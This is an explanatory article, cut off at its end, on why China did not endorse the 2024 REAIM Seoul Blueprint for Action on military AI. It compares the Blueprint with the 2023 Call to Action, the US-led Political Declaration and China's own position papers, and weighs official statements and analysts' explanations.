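# China and the 2024 REAIM Seoul Blueprint for Action on military AI

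## Military AI summits and China's position before Seoul

In September 2024 China sent a delegation to Seoul for the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of intergovernmental meetings about how armed forces use artificial intelligence. Sixty-one states supported the summit's non-binding Blueprint for Action, as South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). China did not support it, although it had endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, as Lee noted for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

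### How REAIM works

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM because the existing talks covered too little. Since 2016 a group of government experts had been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework that bans or restricts particular weapons. According to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, the group agreed eleven non-binding principles in 2019 and then made little progress towards a ban. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. When inviting proposals for the first summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) acknowledged that autonomous weapons had their own "appropriate fora" and said that REAIM would take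 up the broader topic of military AI, which also includes logistics, intelligence analysis and software that helps commanders decide.

Each summit combines an open conference with a closed meeting of ministers and officials. Companies, academics and civil society groups can register alongside governments, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024). About 2,000 people attended the summit in The Hague, and 80 states joined the closed roundtable. The hosts decide which governments to invite, and they left Russia out in 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine. Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined the two founders as hosts by the time of the Seoul summit. Regional workshops had also taken place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online for Europe and North America, according to RSIS, a Singapore school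 of international studies, in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025).

A state endorses a REAIM document by letting the host add its name to a list of supporters. News reports often call this signing, but it creates no legal duty. Names can also be added later. After the 2026 summit in A Coruña, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsing states, while the Spanish Foreign Ministry's page for the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 names "as of today". Because these lists record only supporters, a missing name is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against a UN resolution. The government may object to the text, or it may not have decided yet.

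### The 2023 Call to Action

The first summit met on 15 and 16 February 2023 and ended with a text of 25 short points, which the Government of the Netherlands published as the *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). Most of the points are only acknowledgements, such as that the supporters cannot foresee all the effects of military AI. The supporters promise to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions", and they repeat the importance of safeguards and human oversight. One point is unusually frank in acknowledging that a state that adopts AI too slowly may end up at a military disadvantage, while one that adopts it before enough research and testing may cause harm by accident. The closing part invites states to write national strategies, share good practice and train people. The text does not prohibit any weapon or any use of AI, and it does not mention nuclear weapons.

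Critics thought the text very thin. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that states could now develop military AI however they liked "as long as they can say it is 'responsible'" (Sterling, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, 2023). Just Security also found it vague about concrete measures, but thought it carried some political weight because it committed a large group of states to keeping the subject on the international agenda.

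Accounts differ on how many countries joined. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, and Just Security gives the same number. RSIS later gave the looser figure of "more than 50", while Sterling wrote of more than 60. Courthouse News reported that 60 had joined on the closing day and that twenty others in attendance had not. The higher press figure is probably a rounded count from that day, though none of these accounts explains the difference.

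The Dutch list of endorsing countries includes China, the United States, Britain and France. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text, so China was the only supporter among the members of BRICS at the time. Israel and Austria are also absent from the list. China's later decision not to endorse in Seoul therefore did not reflect a blanket objection to REAIM documents or to appearing on a list with the United States.

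The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) that Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, urged governments at the summit to work through the United Nations and oppose any pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". He also objected to artificial barriers in science and technology. A month later, Just Security wrote that it was uncertain whether China would keep working within REAIM or seek another way to regulate military AI.

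### The US-led Political Declaration

The United States used the same summit to launch its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Neither document referred to the other. The Declaration is also non-binding but much more specific about what a defence ministry should do. The first version had twelve guidelines, and the version that other states began to endorse in November 2023 has ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce that version with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the Declaration.

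Under the ten measures, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep military AI within international law, and senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including weapons. Each system should have an explicit, well-defined use and undergo testing throughout its life. Operators should have enough training to resist automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's recommendations uncritically. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither the measures nor the Call to Action mentions nuclear weapons.

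States that endorse the Declaration say that they will implement these measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and keep meeting with one another. This is a stronger political commitment than the one in The Hague, but it does not create an inspection regime. One measure requires that a state's "relevant defense personnel" be able to audit how developers built a system, and Steene and Jenks explain that this gives no such right to anyone outside that state's defence establishment. Joining would therefore not have given other states a right to inspect Chinese systems.

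Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. The number had reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and 54 when the endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). China was "notably absent", Wang wrote in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* for the *South China Morning Post*. Analysts in her report said Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its own military options, though Chinese officials would presumably put it differently.

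Some Chinese experts distrusted the American effort. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argued that Washington had come to The Hague to present itself as the model of "responsible AI" and gain influence over international rules. They noticed that many speakers wanted to regulate military behavior rather than equipment. One possible reason they suggested was that technologically strong states want to secure their lead before anyone agrees to limits on equipment.

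Zhu and Su also objected to a US defence official's complaint that neither China nor Russia had publicly described its procedures for keeping military AI safe and reliable. They replied that the United States naturally writes its policies sooner because it has more advanced technology and more operational experience, but they did not deny the gap. Their report is not a government statement, and it came out a month after China had endorsed the Call to Action, so suspicion of this kind evidently did not rule out an endorsement.

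### China's own texts

China set out its position on military AI before REAIM existed. On 13 December 2021 Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented a position paper at a CCW review conference in Geneva. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), he described it as China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It has eight headings, from strategic security to international cooperation.

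In the best-known passage, under strategic security, China asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in applying AI to military purposes and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". In spoken remarks, Li said that China opposes using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the *South China Morning Post* reported in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. In the next paragraph, China accepts that countries will develop advanced weapons and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities". Together, the two passages leave room for an ordinary military advantage, so the word "absolute" matters, but China does not define it or give a test for it.

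The paper is more concrete about the weapons themselves. They must be under human control, and people should be able to suspend them at any time. Humans bear the final responsibility, and operators need training. New weapons have to comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. China also wants governments to regulate military AI in tiers, limit the military use of data, avoid fielding technologies prematurely and reduce the risk of proliferation. Neither the paper nor the American text explains how one state could check that another was doing any of this.

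China asks for a "universal international regime" and for norms that rest on broad consensus. It opposes "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the idea of national security, and it wants governments to remove man-made barriers in science and technology. These last demands are more about access to technology than about war, but China put them in a paper on military AI, and Tan made the same complaint about barriers in The Hague. In a working paper on autonomous weapons, China (2022) added that states should balance legitimate defence development against humanitarian concerns and respect every party's need to maintain its own security.

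Much of the 2021 paper is close to what states endorsed in The Hague. Both texts include the warning about premature use, the principle of human responsibility, the training of personnel and a concern for developing countries. The Call to Action omits China's language on absolute advantage, technology barriers and a universal regime, but nothing in it contradicts that language. Judging from the two texts, endorsing it probably required few concessions from China. A similar comparison does not explain why China did not join the Political Declaration, since many of the American measures on testing, training and deactivation also have a counterpart in the Chinese paper. The more visible differences are that Washington wrote the Declaration and that its supporters continue the discussion among themselves.

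In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, China's general statement of principles on AI, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), is mostly about civilian matters. In its one sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using it. The earlier phrase about absolute advantage does not appear. Elsewhere China asks that AI always remain under human control, opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Within days China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General with a covering letter (China, 2023).

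The Initiative therefore contains less about military AI than the 2021 paper, and did not replace it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cited both when it summarised the country's record for the UN in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

### Who speaks for China on military AI

China is represented mostly by diplomats. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control develops policy, organises treaty negotiations and guides China's missions abroad on arms control, according to the ministry. Its deputy director general, Ma Shengkun, led the delegation in Seoul, the state-run newspaper *Global Times* reported in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Tan had led the delegation in The Hague, Shine noted in *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, so the department does not always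 send its own official, but the Foreign Ministry led both times. The disarmament ambassador represents China at the UN in Geneva. Li held that post in 2021, and Shen Jian held it by June 2026, according to Fudan University (2026).

The Ministry of National Defense, which speaks for the armed forces, has kept close to the diplomats' wording in public. On 30 November 2023, a reporter asked its spokesman, Wu Qian, about reports that China and the United States might agree to restrict unsupervised military uses of AI. According to *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, Wu cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and China's papers for the UN, repeated the call for a prudent and responsible attitude, and said that weapon systems should always stay under human control. He neither confirmed nor denied that an agreement was coming.

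Geopolitechs interpreted China's position as "strategic ambiguity" that lets China keep its image as a peaceful power and gain legitimacy for its own autonomous weapons while seeking limits on more advanced American ones. The newsletter also described distrust on both sides. Many in China thought that Washington was promoting arms control while militarising AI as fast as it could, and that it might withdraw from any treaty. The American side felt that China had no interest in arms control for AI weapons. None of this proves what Chinese officials intended, but the loose use of "absolute" in the 2021 paper is consistent with the newsletter's interpretation.

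The military also has its own diplomatic venue, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum. One of the forum's two sponsors, the China Association for Military Science, is subordinate to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*. In 2024 the forum opened on 12 September, two days after the Seoul summit closed, with more than 500 representatives from over 90 countries. Defence Minister Dong Jun addressed it the next day, as Li reported in *China kicks off top security forum amid global tensions* (2024).

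## The Seoul summit and the text China did not endorse

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Ninety-six countries sent government representatives, according to an early Reuters report in Dawn. The open part of the programme had three keynote panels and 47 breakout sessions. On the second day, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul chaired a roundtable of ministers and officials, where delegations gave their national views on general approaches, concerns and international cooperation, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The hosts announced the Blueprint for Action at the closing session that followed.

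### Who endorsed the Blueprint

The ministry counted 61 supporting states, and The Japan Times (2024) gave 60. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gave 63. Late additions may explain the higher number. The nuclear-armed supporters included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

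The number of governments that attended without endorsing is also approximate. Lee put it at roughly 30, but if 61 of the 96 endorsed the text, 35 did not, which fits the "over a third" in The Japan Times. China was one of many that did not endorse. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had done so by January 2025, according to RSIS.

The Japan Times also included Russia among the participants that refused to back the document, probably by mistake. Palayer and Bruun write that the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) gives the same account. China was invited and sent a delegation, so its decision not to endorse the document needs a different explanation.

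### China's part in the summit

Ma Shengkun, the arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that military AI has significant implications for international peace and security. He said all countries, especially major powers, should therefore use it prudently and responsibly, respect other countries' security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He encouraged governments to assess risks, train personnel and adopt "graded and specialized management", which resembles the tiered regulation in China's 2021 position paper. Global Times, relaying Xinhua, did not report any comment from him on the Blueprint.

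At the ministerial roundtable, China also pointed to its own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The delegation presented five principles: a prudent and responsible attitude, developing AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. Spokesperson Mao Ning listed them the next day and said they were well recognised by other parties (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024).

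Chinese academics took part too. Two days before the ministerial roundtable, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held a China-EU dialogue in Seoul. CISS (2024) reported that participants worked through scenarios and discussed AI in military decision-making and how to reduce its risks.

The South Korean Foreign Ministry invited CISS to the summit. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, spoke at a session organised by Microsoft and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. She described the unofficial dialogue on AI and security that CISS runs with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and argued that such talks can build trust between China and the United States. CISS then held a breakout session on the risks of military AI and building trust, with experts from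 institutions including Anthropic, UNIDIR, Peking University and American University, according to CISS (2024). None of these academics spoke for the Chinese government, but their presence makes it hard to describe China's conduct in Seoul as a boycott.

### The Blueprint in outline

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has a short introduction and 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts. Paragraphs 1 to 6 are about international peace and security. They list benefits, such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control, and risks, including biased data, misuse and escalation. They also name the applications that deserve particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and cyber operations.

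The second part, paragraphs 7 to 12, is about putting responsible AI into practice through international law, national strategies, a list of principles, testing and legal reviews. Paragraphs 13 to 20 cover future governance and call for an open discussion among states with different security concerns, more help for developing countries, and work on data.

The supporters mostly affirm, recognise, stress or acknowledge things. They "commit" in only three paragraphs, to discussing possible safeguards (paragraph 10), strengthening cooperation on capacity-building (16) and continuing the dialogue (20). The text does not require governments to give up weapons or accept inspections. Two paragraphs offer some reassurance to armed forces that want to adopt AI quickly. According to paragraph 12, work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and innovation without hampering them, and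 paragraph 18 recommends a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance.

### The nuclear passage and where it came from

In paragraph 5, supporters stress the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, whether to states or to terrorists, and say that AI should support disarmament. They call it "especially crucial" that people stay involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

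The Blueprint's provision on nuclear weapons covers more than the decision to launch. Information for that decision may come from early-warning sensors and intelligence analysis, and carrying out the decision involves passing orders down to the forces. A government that wanted to use AI in any of these functions would have to consider whether the function was "critical", a word the Blueprint does not define. It could still use AI in a critical function as long as people remained involved and in control.

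The wording comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments used it to describe their own "long-standing policy". The United States then extended it to all states in the first version of its Political Declaration, under which "States should maintain" such control, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*.

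Washington dropped the sentence when it revised the Declaration later in 2023. Palayer and Bruun explain that some states saw the sentence as legitimising nuclear weapons and were reluctant to join. The Blueprint restored it with the qualification "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", apparently to address that objection.

China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises, but it did not help write the 2022 paper. In it, the three governments also criticised Russia by name and urged all nuclear powers to be open about their doctrine and budgets. Neither the criticism nor the call for openness is in the Blueprint. But by endorsing the Blueprint, China would still have accepted a formula on nuclear weapons that three other nuclear powers had written for themselves.

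The Blueprint is a non-binding document about military AI in general and does not impose a ban. Its passage on nuclear weapons takes up part of one paragraph, but some news coverage treated it as the whole agreement. *Fortune* ran AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control".

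The article was more careful than its *Fortune* headline and said that the text was not legally binding. However, AFP cut the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" from the nuclear sentence, which made it appear to cover every action connected with nuclear use. AFP also quoted a line about the need for "further discussions" as an admission that states were struggling to keep up with military AI, but in the Blueprint that line is only about data governance.

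China's absence from the list does not show that it wanted to let machines decide on nuclear use, though the headline could also give that impression. Two months later, Xi Jinping joined President Biden in affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

### Irresponsible actors, the use of force and oversight

In paragraph 6 the supporters call for strong controls to keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing potentially harmful military AI. Paragraph 5 refers to "state and non-state actors including terrorist groups", but paragraph 6 does not specify who the irresponsible actors are. A reader could take the phrase to mean terrorists or to include governments, so the paragraph could support an argument for export controls. It adds the safeguard that the controls should not undermine "equitable access" to AI outside the military. But the same chips and models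 often have both civilian and military uses, and the text offers no way of separating the two.

Paragraph 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of military AI, and for appropriate measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". It applies to all military AI, not only weapons. But each government can decide how much involvement is "appropriate", so a state could endorse the paragraph and still give a weapon considerable autonomy.

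In paragraph 10, the supporters commit only to "further discussions" and dialogue on developing measures such as rigorous testing, formal verification, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and clear accountability. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Lee that the document laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could take confidence-building measures, but it does neither in any detail. The introduction mentions that risks need assessing, and paragraph 11 encourages states to develop confidence-building measures without describing any. The RSIS commentary was more accurate in finding no guidance on implementation and no institution to carry it out.

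Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint acknowledges other work under way, listing REAIM's own summits and expert commission first, then the US-led Political Declaration, and then the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. It says all these efforts should be "synergistic and complementary". A government could endorse the Blueprint without joining the Declaration or accepting any of its measures, but it would be putting its name to a text that lists a declaration written in Washington alongside UN bodies. China had stayed out of that declaration, and the paragraph does not mention China's Global AI Governance Initiative or its 2021 position paper.

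### What was new since The Hague

Much of the Blueprint resembles text that China had already accepted in the Call to Action, as published by the Government of the Netherlands.

| Blueprint paragraph | Closest part of the Call to Action | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1: peace and stability | Introduction, point 1 | Little |
| 2: benefits | Point 2 | Adds peacekeeping and arms control monitoring |
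| 3: risks | Introduction, point 3 | Adds arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict |
| 4: high-impact uses | None | Lists five areas for particular attention |
| 5: weapons of mass destruction | None | All new, including the nuclear passage |
| 6: irresponsible actors | None | All new |
| 7: international law | Introduction | Names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law |
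| 8: national strategies | Point 19 | Adds legislation |
| 9: principles | Points 6, 12 and 13 | Adds control over the use of force and the ability to explain and trace outputs |
| 10: testing and oversight | Point 8 | Adds a list of measures to discuss |
| 11: legal reviews and confidence-building | Point 14, on sharing good practice | Adds both subjects |
| 12: research and innovation | None | Adds reassurance that research can continue |
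| 13: common understanding | Points 4 and 18 | Little |
| 14: open discussion | Points 9, 15 and 16 | Adds states' differing security concerns |
| 15 and 16: capacity-building | Points 15 and 18 | Adds a commitment to strengthen cooperation |
| 17: data | Point 10 | Weaker than in 2023 |
| 18: style of governance | Point 16, on balanced discussion | Adds flexibility and realism |
| 19: other initiatives | Points 5 and 20 | Names them, including the Political Declaration |
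| 20: further dialogue | Point 17 | Adds young people |

The Blueprint's biggest additions are in paragraphs 4 to 6, which have no real counterpart in the earlier Hague document. Much of the rest makes general promises more specific. For example, the Hague document promises that military AI will be used in line with international legal obligations, while the Blueprint names the main bodies of law and encourages procedures for reviewing whether a system is legal.

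The Blueprint is weaker than the 2023 text in places. In 2023, China and the other supporters agreed that states should establish mechanisms for data protection and data quality from the early design phase on. The Seoul text only acknowledges a need for "further discussions" on data governance, although RSIS named data as one of the three most promising subjects. It also omits the 2023 warning against premature adoption, even though China had given the same warning in 2021.

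### Where the text matches China's own principles

Several of the new passages are close to what China was already saying. Paragraph 3 adds arms races and miscalculation to the list of risks, and Ma also mentioned both in his remarks to the summit. He asked countries to respect one another's security concerns, and paragraph 14 at least recognises that these concerns differ. China (2022) had asked states to ensure that weapons and means of warfare comply with international humanitarian law, which paragraph 7 names. The principle that responsibility can never pass to machines restates the Chinese position that humans bear the final responsibility.

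China's wording on human control of weapons was firmer than the Blueprint's. China's 2021 paper said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", in the translation quoted by CNA, an American research organisation. The word "relevant" leaves open which systems are covered, but "must" is a stronger demand than the "appropriate" involvement in paragraph 9(e). Unlike the Blueprint, though, the Chinese sentence does not single out nuclear weapons or address the information that reaches a leader before a decision.

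China's position and the Blueprint also partly agree on access to technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in April 2025 that China's five principles include reducing proliferation risks while "not hindering innovation and peaceful uses". Paragraph 6 balances these aims in a similar way but omits China's usual objection to technology barriers. Because the ministry gave this explanation seven months after Seoul, it is better evidence of what the principles meant to China than of what Ma said at the summit.

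Like the Call to Action, the Blueprint leaves out China's demand that states refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". Global Times did not report Ma using the phrase in Seoul, but the ministry used it again in the 2025 submission, under the first of the five principles.

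## Why China did not endorse: official statements and outside explanations

Chinese officials do not appear to have explained publicly why China did not endorse the Blueprint. They stated general views on military AI before and after the summit, and outside analysts offered their own explanations. Most of these explanations rest on long-standing features of Chinese policy, but those features had not stopped China from endorsing the Call to Action nineteen months earlier.

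### What Chinese officials said

On 11 September 2024, the day after the summit closed, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of China's participation. Mao pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, spoke of reaching consensus on military AI through dialogue, and listed the five principles the delegation had presented in Seoul. She said China would "remain open and constructive" but did not mention the Blueprint.

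The question did not mention China's decision either. Reuters and AFP had both reported the decision the day before, and both asked questions at the same briefing. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they asked about European investment, floods in Vietnam and American tariffs. Mao did not mention the decision, but the transcript does not show her refusing to answer a question about it. China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP on the day of the decision.

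In its article on Mao's remarks, Global Times complained that "some foreign media including Reuters" had "hyped" China's place among roughly 30 countries that did not back the document. The newspaper did not dispute that China was among them, but gave no reason for the decision.

No comment on the Seoul summit from China's Ministry of National Defense has come to light. At the ministry's regular press conference on 26 September, a day after China launched an intercontinental ballistic missile into the Pacific, spokesman Zhang Xiaogang defended the country's nuclear policy, according to the ministry's *China strictly follows nuclear policy of no first use of nuclear weapons* (2024). He also criticised a joint statement by the Quad, a grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, according to CRI's *The MND* (2024), and called for steadier military ties with Washington.

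The defence ministry's nearest statement on military AI is from November 2023. According to the ministry's transcript, its spokesman Wu Qian opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security, and offered to seek consensus on norms. He spoke ten months before the Seoul summit, so his remarks are at most background to China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint.

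China probably decided not to endorse the Blueprint, though it may still have been undecided. REAIM hosts accept late endorsements, but in February 2026 RSIS still described the United States as the only one of the two countries to have supported the text. By then China had had seventeen months, which is a long time to clear a non-binding document.

China came closest to giving an official reason in October 2024, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee). Disarmament ambassador Shen Jian said that China supports "the due role of United Nations" on military AI and opposes "attempts of forming exclusive groups and creating technological barriers" (*Statement by Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate*, 2024). He repeated the five principles and cited the position paper China had presented under the CCW.

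Shen did not name REAIM, and he may not have had it in mind. Earlier in the speech, he had attacked a "certain state" for creating "closed and exclusive small circles" in the name of "digital solidarity", almost certainly referring to US cyber and digital policy. "Exclusive" is an odd description of a summit that 96 countries attended, including China, although the hosts had kept Russia out. The US-led Political Declaration fits the description better. China had also used much the same language about exclusive groups and barriers in 2023, the year it endorsed the Call to Action.

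### Chinese commentary

The fullest Chinese explanation concerns a later summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, where neither China nor the United States endorsed the Pathways to Action. Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave reasons for both countries' decisions. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes them in English.

According to the summary, Jin thought China had doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use" and about the lack of any mechanism to offset the lead of the countries that developed the technology first. In Jin's view, the existing framework could therefore entrench Western dominance and narrow the choices of developing countries, and some provisions might carry an ideological bias, though the summary does not identify those provisions. Jin also thought China needs room to research, develop and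 deploy its own systems because it is catching up quickly in military AI.

Jin added two obstacles that he thought China and the United States shared. Military AI involves secrets, so states cannot easily verify that others are following the rules, and each fears that a rival will cheat while it complies. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can write rules. He said both governments saw the declaration as incomplete and of little value as a commitment.

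These reasons are in tension, because a state that wants room to develop its own weapons should prefer a vague, weak text to a stronger one. Jin could answer that China wants firm rules for the leading states and latitude for those behind, which would be consistent. His complaint about vagueness does not explain the Seoul decision well, since China had endorsed the Call to Action, which was vaguer than the Blueprint. His point about room for development explains it better, because a more specific text is more likely to restrict development. However, Jin is a journalist explaining a later decision, and where the summary has "China believes", it is hard to tell whether he was reporting an official view or inferring one.

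Chinese scholars have written little on the Seoul decision. The account by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that took experts to the summit, describes their sessions in detail but does not mention the Blueprint. Before Seoul, Zhu and Su had argued that developed countries such as the United States and those of Europe use non-binding norms, or "soft rules", to gain an advantage. Their argument is close to Jin's complaint about Western dominance and shows that the idea was circulating among Chinese experts by 2023.

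More general Chinese writing on AI governance suggests a similar explanation. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) surveyed this writing in *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance* and found scholars complaining that the West stigmatises China and is unwilling to cooperate with it. Many of them recommend that China work with developing countries instead. If China followed that advice, it would have little reason to put effort into a document associated with the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain, though Kenya was also a co-host.

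### Authorship, rivalry and the choice of forum

Arthur Herman, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, gave Fox News (2024) one of the first outside explanations. He said China is "always wary" of any international agreement it has not helped design, and sees such multilateral efforts as attempts to limit its use of AI for military advantage. He did not think the decision of about thirty countries not to endorse the blueprint was necessarily a cause for concern.

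This explanation has some merit. China was not one of the five co-hosts, and the Blueprint mentions the US declaration but not China's initiative. But wariness of other people's agreements is not enough to explain the decision, because China had endorsed the Call to Action. Palayer and Bruun record that China and the United States also both adopted the Bletchley Declaration, on the risks of the most advanced AI models, at a British summit in November 2023. Perhaps China will accept foreign drafts that require very little, but then its decision depends on the content rather than on who wrote it.

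China's conduct changed in 2024. In May, four months before the REAIM summit, South Korea hosted the follow-up to the Bletchley summit. Ministers from 27 states and the European Union affirmed a statement there, but China did not. Palayer and Bruun call the reasons unclear and mention speculation that the summit could be seen as promoting a Western-centric view of AI governance. In both the REAIM and Bletchley series, then, China endorsed the first document and declined the second. Two cases are limited evidence, but they are a reason to look for something that had changed by mid-2024.

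Rivalry with the United States is the most common explanation and the hardest to test. The Carnegie Council (2024), a New York ethics institute, named heightened geopolitical competition and disagreement over what "responsible AI" means as immediate obstacles to shared rules. Woojoo Hong, writing for the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, described US-China competition as central to the Seoul summit. But the two countries were already rivals in February 2023, when both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, so rivalry alone does not explain why China did not endorse the Blueprint in September 2024.

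Relations between the Chinese and US militaries were also not especially bad in September 2024. *China calls on US to stabilize, improve military ties* (China Daily, 2024) reports that a Chinese and an American theatre commander had just spoken by video, a Pentagon official attended the Xiangshan Forum, and the two defence establishments held a round of policy talks. If China wanted to avoid being listed alongside the United States, it had less reason to withhold its endorsement in 2026, when the United States did not endorse either.

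Hong thought that China prefers frameworks led by the UN to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. The evidence for this is good. On 1 July 2024, ten weeks before the summit, China had introduced a resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries, which the General Assembly adopted. Hong suggested that Beijing may therefore feel it is already playing a larger part in writing global norms. Shen's October speech is consistent with this preference. However, the Chinese ambassador in The Hague had also urged governments to work through the UN, and China still endorsed the Call to Action. A preference for the UN explains where China puts its effort, but not why it could support a REAIM text in one year and not in the next.

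Russia objected to the forum openly. When the Netherlands and South Korea took many of the Blueprint's ideas to the General Assembly in late 2024, Russia voted against their resolution. According to Palayer and Bruun's summary of its explanation, Russia feared that the resolution would fragment existing talks and pre-empt future rules. It also complained that terms were unclear and that the text reflected the views of a non-inclusive group. China made no such complaint about REAIM in public and sent a delegation to the next summit.

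China also did not oppose the UN resolution or abstain. This is equally consistent with China objecting to the forum more than the ideas, and with it objecting to the Blueprint's reference to weapons of mass destruction, which the resolution's sponsors had dropped.

### Military freedom and a more concrete text

Some analysts think China did not want to constrain itself. Hong reported that unnamed observers suspected that it wanted to compete with the United States in bringing AI into its armed forces as quickly as possible. American restrictions on advanced semiconductors had made this harder, and Hong concluded that Beijing was cautious about endorsing frameworks that could hinder its goal of leading in AI and military technology by 2030. Analysts had said something similar a year earlier in Wang's report on the Political Declaration.

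A wish to avoid limits on military AI does not easily explain China's decision, because the Blueprint restricts very little and the United States endorsed it while pursuing the same technology. China's limited access to advanced chips could even have been a reason to endorse, since a country that cannot buy the best hardware might gain from limits that apply to everyone.

A better version of this explanation is that the summits were moving towards action. Government representatives told Lee that the Blueprint was more action-oriented than the Call to Action. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that the process was moving on from shared understanding, and that "we will never have the whole world on board", as Asia Financial reported. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR warned in DW's report that many countries might not engage if the process went too fast. His colleague Yasmin Afina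 said of the 2026 summit that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, according to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

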